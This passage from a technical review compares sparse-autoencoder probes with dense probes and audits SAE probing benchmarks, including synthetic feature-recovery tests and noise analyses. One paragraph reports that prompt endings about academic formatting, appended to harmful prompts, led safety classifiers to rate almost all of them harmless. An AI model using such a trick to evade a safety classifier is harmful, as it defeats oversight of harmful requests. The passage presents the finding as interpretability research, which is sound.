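Defenders of SAEs reply that prediction was never their main purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. A researcher who trains a dense probe for basketball players must first choose that concept and label examples. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so a researcher can test which ones predict, for example, how many people click on a headline. Those latents may represent a familiar concept that nobody had thought to test.

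This protects the claim that SAEs help people find explanations and generate hypotheses, for which there is some direct evidence. Smith and colleagues noticed from a question-mark latent that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before training any of the probes in their comparison, so the dense probe also benefited from what they had learned from the SAE.

Bricken and colleagues used a latent to predict how a classifier would fail. The latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, and the classifier treated it as a sign of harmlessness. They wrote three endings that activated the latent and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the one trained on raw activations rated almost all 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Endings they derived from the most heavily weighted entries of the raw activations, such as thanking the model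 in advance, were much less effective.

Individual entries of the original activations are also a weak baseline for this purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues took the dense probe that separates ChatGPT's writing from human writing and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. It was most active on punctuation, which reveals the same shortcut as their punctuation latent. They concede that SAEs have practical advantages, since public tools already provide descriptions of many latents. An SAE can also show several separate patterns, whereas a dense probe gives one combined score. But the descriptions can be wrong, as when a latent that detects Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

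The reply doesn't defend the claim that SAE latents are a better basis for detecting a concept that someone can already name and label. It also weakens sparse probing as evidence for SAEs, because every task in SAEBench and SAE-Probes is about a known concept. If losing to a dense probe on such tasks reveals little about whether an SAE serves its purpose, a high score on them isn't direct evidence that it does.

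An SAE may not have a latent for everything a model represents. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe trained with labels predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that property.

### Dense probes with equal capacity

In practice, SAE probes usually don't beat the best available probe, but whether SAE latents are a good way to describe activations is a separate question. A logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B's activations fits 3,584 weights, while a probe on 16 latents fits 16. A comparison meant to judge the latents themselves should give the dense probe as little freedom to fit the data as the sparse one.

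Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments don't test this, because they chose each dense method's capacity by its validation score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* doesn't either, because it compares 20 selected latents with a dense probe that has hundreds or thousands of inputs. Three other comparisons come closer to testing it.

| Study | What is equal | What still differs | Result |
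|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | Number of inputs (k) | The SAE offers more candidates | SAE ahead, about 0.72 to 0.65 in accuracy at k = 1 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Type and depth of classifier | The SAE offers more candidates and trained on extra biology text | SAE ahead |
| Smith and colleagues | Number of weights, with a dense probe on both sides | One probe reads the SAE's reconstruction | Original activations ahead, by 0.04 to 0.05 in AUC on new kinds of prompt |

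The second comparison used decision trees, which classify a prompt by applying a short series of yes-or-no tests, each to a single input. With at most five tests per prompt, a tree can't combine thousands of weak signals as logistic regression can. Trees on latents did better than trees on raw activation entries, although both did worse than logistic regression. This result would be expected if single latents match useful concepts better than single raw entries do. The third comparison concerns the information the SAE loses rather than how easy its latents are to use.

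Raw entries are also a weak baseline, and principal components would be a stronger one. Like latents, principal components come from unlabelled activations, and an experimenter could select the best k of them by the same difference in class means. The two can differ, as in the neutrino study, where a single principal component combined two properties of the data that separate latents had captured. Kantamneni and colleagues included a probe on principal components, but they used validation data to choose the number of components, up to 100, instead of matching it to k.

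Matching the capacity of two probes also means accounting for the search over latents. Korznikov and colleagues' Frozen Encoder baseline comes close to matching that search, and their trained SAEs beat it, so learned latents have an advantage over arbitrary directions on SAEBench's tasks. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with scarce data, flipped labels or unfamiliar text, where SAE probes were expected to help most.

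## Tests on synthetic data and audits of the probing benchmark

Nobody knows which features a real language model uses, so the controls described so far can only compare one probe score with another. On synthetic data, researchers choose the features and build every activation vector from them. They can then check whether an SAE has found the directions of those features, and whether SAEs that find more of them also get better probe scores.

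### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as

x = Σ b_i c_i f_i

where f_i is the direction of feature i, b_i is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and c_i is a random strength. About 20 features are active in each vector. In one version, all features are equally common. In the other, the commonest are active in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to how often latents fire on real text. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

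When feature frequencies varied, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary so that each part can reconstruct the activations by itself.) When the frequencies were equal, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance.

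The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, so the percentages understate how much of the activity they captured. Under the frequency distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent features, making up a fraction q of the total, account for about 1 − 10^(−4.3q) of all firings. If the SAEs recovered exactly the most common features, 7% to 9% of features would account for 50% to 59% of firings, and the 43% that TopK recovered would account for nearly 99%. This calculation is idealised and is not a published result. It suggests that an SAE could miss most features and still do well on a benchmark of common concepts, which most probing tasks test.

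Korznikov and colleagues trained no probes on this data. Recovery can't substitute for a probe score because it depends on the decoder, whereas a probe uses the encoder's output. Even an encoder with the correct directions would give noisy readings in 100 dimensions. If every active feature has strength 1, the other active features add noise with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45, to the reading for any one feature. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then have readings at least as high as a typical active one. By the formula used earlier for random directions, a probe on a perfectly aligned latent would be about 87% accurate on balanced classes.

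Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to the simplified data, because frozen versions of TopK do about as well as the trained version on real activations. But they also argue that the metrics used on real activations can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. If so, the similar scores don't establish their explanation, since TopK might recover more of a language model's features than the other designs without this showing up in the metrics.

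### Probes and SAEs on the same synthetic features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured both recovery and classification on a larger and more structured set of features. Its data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the features are arranged in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. This imitates the relation between concepts such as "dog" and "golden retriever". Interference is also milder than in 100 dimensions. The same calculation gives noise of about 0.21, about the same as for Gemma-2-2B with 100 features active at once.

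The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real SAEs to be narrower than the set of features in a language model. They use two main scores:

- Matched cosine pairs each latent with a different feature so as to maximise the total similarity, then averages the absolute cosine over the pairs. It measures recovery.
- F1, the measure from the part-of-speech experiment, here scores each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction.

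The best SAEs reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regressions trained on the activation vectors with the true labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs fall well short of supervised probes even when every feature is a linear direction, as SAEs assume.

However, the two averages cover different features. The probe average covers one probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The SAE average is taken over latents, so it counts a feature more than once if several latents match it and leaves out any feature that no latent matches, which probably favours the SAE. The thresholds favour the probes, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1 but counted a latent as firing whenever it was above zero. The SAEs are probably worse detectors, but the gap of 0.09 doesn't reliably measure how much worse. A fairer test would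 use the same 4,096 features, choose the best latent for each, and tune its threshold to maximise F1 too.

F1 is also stricter than the accuracy used in sparse probing. Suppose a feature is active in 0.5% of vectors, a latent fires on 88% of those vectors, and 88% of its firings are correct. Its F1 is 0.88, but it fires on only about 0.06% of the vectors without the feature, so its accuracy on balanced classes would be about 94%.

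### Whether the rankings agree

In *SynthSAEBench*, F1 and matched cosine broadly agree on which designs are best. Matryoshka leads on both at most values of L0, although its reconstructions are poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK score similarly on both. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstruct best but score badly on both metrics. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAE's reconstructions improved while its F1 and matched cosine fell. The SAE was evidently using accidental overlaps between features to reduce its error.

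F1 and matched cosine agree less well when L0 changes. As more latents fire, each detects more of its feature's occurrences but also fires more often when the feature is absent. F1 therefore falls as L0 rises for most designs, while matched cosine stays level or rises.

Different research groups' tests also rank the designs differently. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on the same synthetic data, Matryoshka ranked last by average highest cosine similarity between true and learned features.

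| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Average highest cosine, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Average highest cosine, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The two studies must differ either in dictionary size or in what the average covers, because an average of 0.825 over all 16,384 features would be impossible with 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of latents that never fire, and did not test plain TopK.

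A third set of experiments suggests that TopK's advantage is even less general. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the number of features in 768 dimensions, with 60 active at a time. The table gives the matched cosine when all features are equally common.

| Number of features | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
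| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

Here the older ReLU design does better than TopK above 3,072 features, and both eventually fail. Choi and colleagues propose a method that has no encoder and instead solves an optimisation problem for each activation vector. It recovers nearly all features in all 16 of their settings, so the data doesn't explain these failures.

Choi and colleagues also found that an SAE can have the right directions but inaccurate activations. In the ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, the decoder was almost perfect, but the correlation between the latents' activations and the true strengths was only 0.833. It rose to 0.975 when they kept the decoder and recomputed the activations by optimisation. Probes on the original latents would therefore underestimate the quality of the decoder.

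### Whether better recovery means better probe scores

Chanin tested this directly in the benchmark audit of May 2026, using 35 SAEs (five designs at seven values of L0) trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data. The test used 92 yes-or-no probing tasks. Some were to detect whether a single feature was active, and others to detect a combination of two or three, since a human concept may correspond to several features. An SAE with 4,096 latents should mostly learn the 4,096 most common features, so tasks about rarer features served as a negative control.

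The table shows the rank correlation between probe accuracy and matched cosine. A value of 1 would mean that the SAEs have the same order on both measures.

| What the probe has to predict | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| A combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
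| One rare feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A combination of rare features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Probe scores therefore contain information about recovery, mainly for features that the SAE is likely to have learned. This is the best evidence that sparse probing measures something about the quality of an SAE. The correlation with F1 is weaker. For one common feature, it is 0.31 at k = 1 and −0.22 at k = 16. Chanin points out that a probe learns its own threshold, so a latent that fires too often can still score well on probing.

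A high score doesn't imply good recovery, even when the rankings correlate. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single common features, while matched cosine ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probes on an entire dictionary are similarly insensitive to differences between SAEs. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), a new SAE scored 93.71% with all latents available, and the ReLU SAE it was fine-tuned from scored 93.69%. The differences on individual tasks were about as large as the probe's random variation.

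The negative control also worked less well on other versions of the data. When features were active more often, or varied more in strength, the correlation for single rare features rose to about 0.7. Chanin attributes this to latents for common features that happen to correlate with the rare ones. Each of these versions had only nine SAEs, four of them artificial controls, so the exact values are uncertain.

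### What synthetic features leave out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their test as a lower bound on difficulty, since an SAE design that fails when all features are straight directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that data more realistic than their independent features would only be harder. Both arguments assume that the other settings of the synthetic data are no harsher than in a real model, but nobody knows the right settings. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, changing only the number of features took the ReLU SAE from near-perfect recovery to failure. *SynthSAEBench* has about as much overlap between features as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If Gemma-2-2B has far fewer features, the synthetic test is harder than the real model in this respect.

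Synthetic data also lacks most of the shortcuts that make probe scores on language models hard to interpret. It has no words, text lengths or licence notices, and each label is a feature or a simple combination of features. Even if probing and recovery agree well on synthetic data, a probe on real text may still rely on such shortcuts, and concepts such as "dentist" may not correspond to single directions in a language model.

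### How much the scores vary by chance

The rest of the audit used SAEs for real language models. Chanin first ran each benchmark five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The smallest difference that a comparison of two single scores can detect with 95% confidence is

t × s × √2 ≈ 3.93 s

where s is the standard deviation over the five runs and t, which is 2.78 here, allows for having only five of them.

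| Suite | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SAEBench, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| SAE-Probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SAE-Probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

SAE-Probes is much less noisy with one latent, which Chanin attributes to its larger number of datasets and its use of cross-validation to set the probe's penalty. Korznikov and colleagues reported a difference of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder with one latent, which is below SAEBench's threshold of 0.035 for single runs.

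These thresholds cover only the randomness of the evaluation. Retraining the same SAE with a new seed changes the score more. For the fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, the standard deviation over three seeds was between 0.026 and 0.039 for probes on one latent. With a standard deviation of 0.03, two designs would have to differ by about 8 points for a reliable difference if each was trained once, and by about 7 if each was trained three times. These estimates apply the usual formulas to the published values.

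Differences between designs are usually smaller than that. At an L0 of 160, BatchTopK scored 1.7 points higher than JumpReLU at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but JumpReLU scored 0.7 points higher at layer 19 and 3.2 points higher on Llama 3 8B. The effect of more training data can be just as hard to detect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE design scored 0.717 on single-latent probing after training on the smallest dataset and 0.706 after training on a hundred times as much data. Its automated interpretability score rose from 0.687 to 0.763 over the same range. Either the extra data didn't help with the concepts in the probing tasks, or the probes were too noisy to show that it did.

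The choice of tasks also affects how SAEs compare. On SAEBench with one latent, the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.756, 3.4 points more than the one with 65,000. On SAE-Probes, both averaged 0.763. Each figure is a mean of five runs, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The smaller SAE's advantage on SAEBench's few topics does not seem to extend to a wider range.

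### Telling similar SAEs apart

Chanin also tested whether the benchmarks can distinguish SAEs in practice. The easier test repeatedly scored four clearly different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with 50 or 100 active latents) during 1.5 billion tokens of training. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the random variation between checkpoints of the same SAE. It was 5.4 to 6.6 for SAE-Probes and 2.8 to 4.2 for SAEBench, compared with 14.2 for reconstruction error. Scores on both suites rose during training, as they should if SAEs improve.

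The harder test compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one training setting. With three training seeds for each version, Chanin could divide the variation in scores into three parts.

| Score | Due to the version | Due to the training seed | Due to the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| SAEBench, k = 5 | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| SAE-Probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
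| SAE-Probes, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |

In simulations with pure noise, the share due to the version exceeded 20% less than 0.1% of the time. By that standard, SAE-Probes detects a difference between the versions at k = 1 and k = 5, and SAEBench doesn't. With one latent on SAEBench, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. This would happen by chance 38% of the time, so it isn't unusual, but it illustrates how little can be concluded from a single run. SAE-Probes also had three different winners at k = 16.

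### The score of a random encoder

The audit includes a control similar to the Frozen Encoder but with no training. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, replaced its weights with random ones, and set a single threshold for all latents so that about as many fired as before. In a separate control, Chanin kept the encoder intact and shuffled the decoder directions among the latents.

| Accuracy at k = 5 | SAEBench, three datasets | SAE-Probes |
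|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 |

Shuffling the decoder made no real difference, which confirms that sparse probing does not use the decoder. On SAEBench, the random encoder's retained share is 0.244 / 0.358, or 68%, which falls within the range of 66% to 80% for the Frozen Encoders at k = 5. The share on SAE-Probes would be 64% if chance is 0.5, but that figure is doubtful because the same SAE has an accuracy of only 0.806 on SAE-Probes elsewhere in the audit. Chanin attributes such differences to a smaller selection of datasets, but that selection applies only to other benchmarks. Chanin warns that someone could mistake the random encoder for a weak but meaningful SAE.

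Despite this, Chanin recommends reporting both probing suites by default. SAE-Probes is the most reliable benchmark in the audit, although it still separates versions of the same design poorly. SAEBench's suite is adequate for detecting large differences, and is more precise with five latents than with one. It can therefore detect the gap of 8 to 12 points between trained SAEs and Frozen Encoders at k = 5, but a single run with one latent can't show whether a Frozen Decoder matches a trained SAE. Scoring Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs on SAE-Probes would give a more precise answer without any new training.
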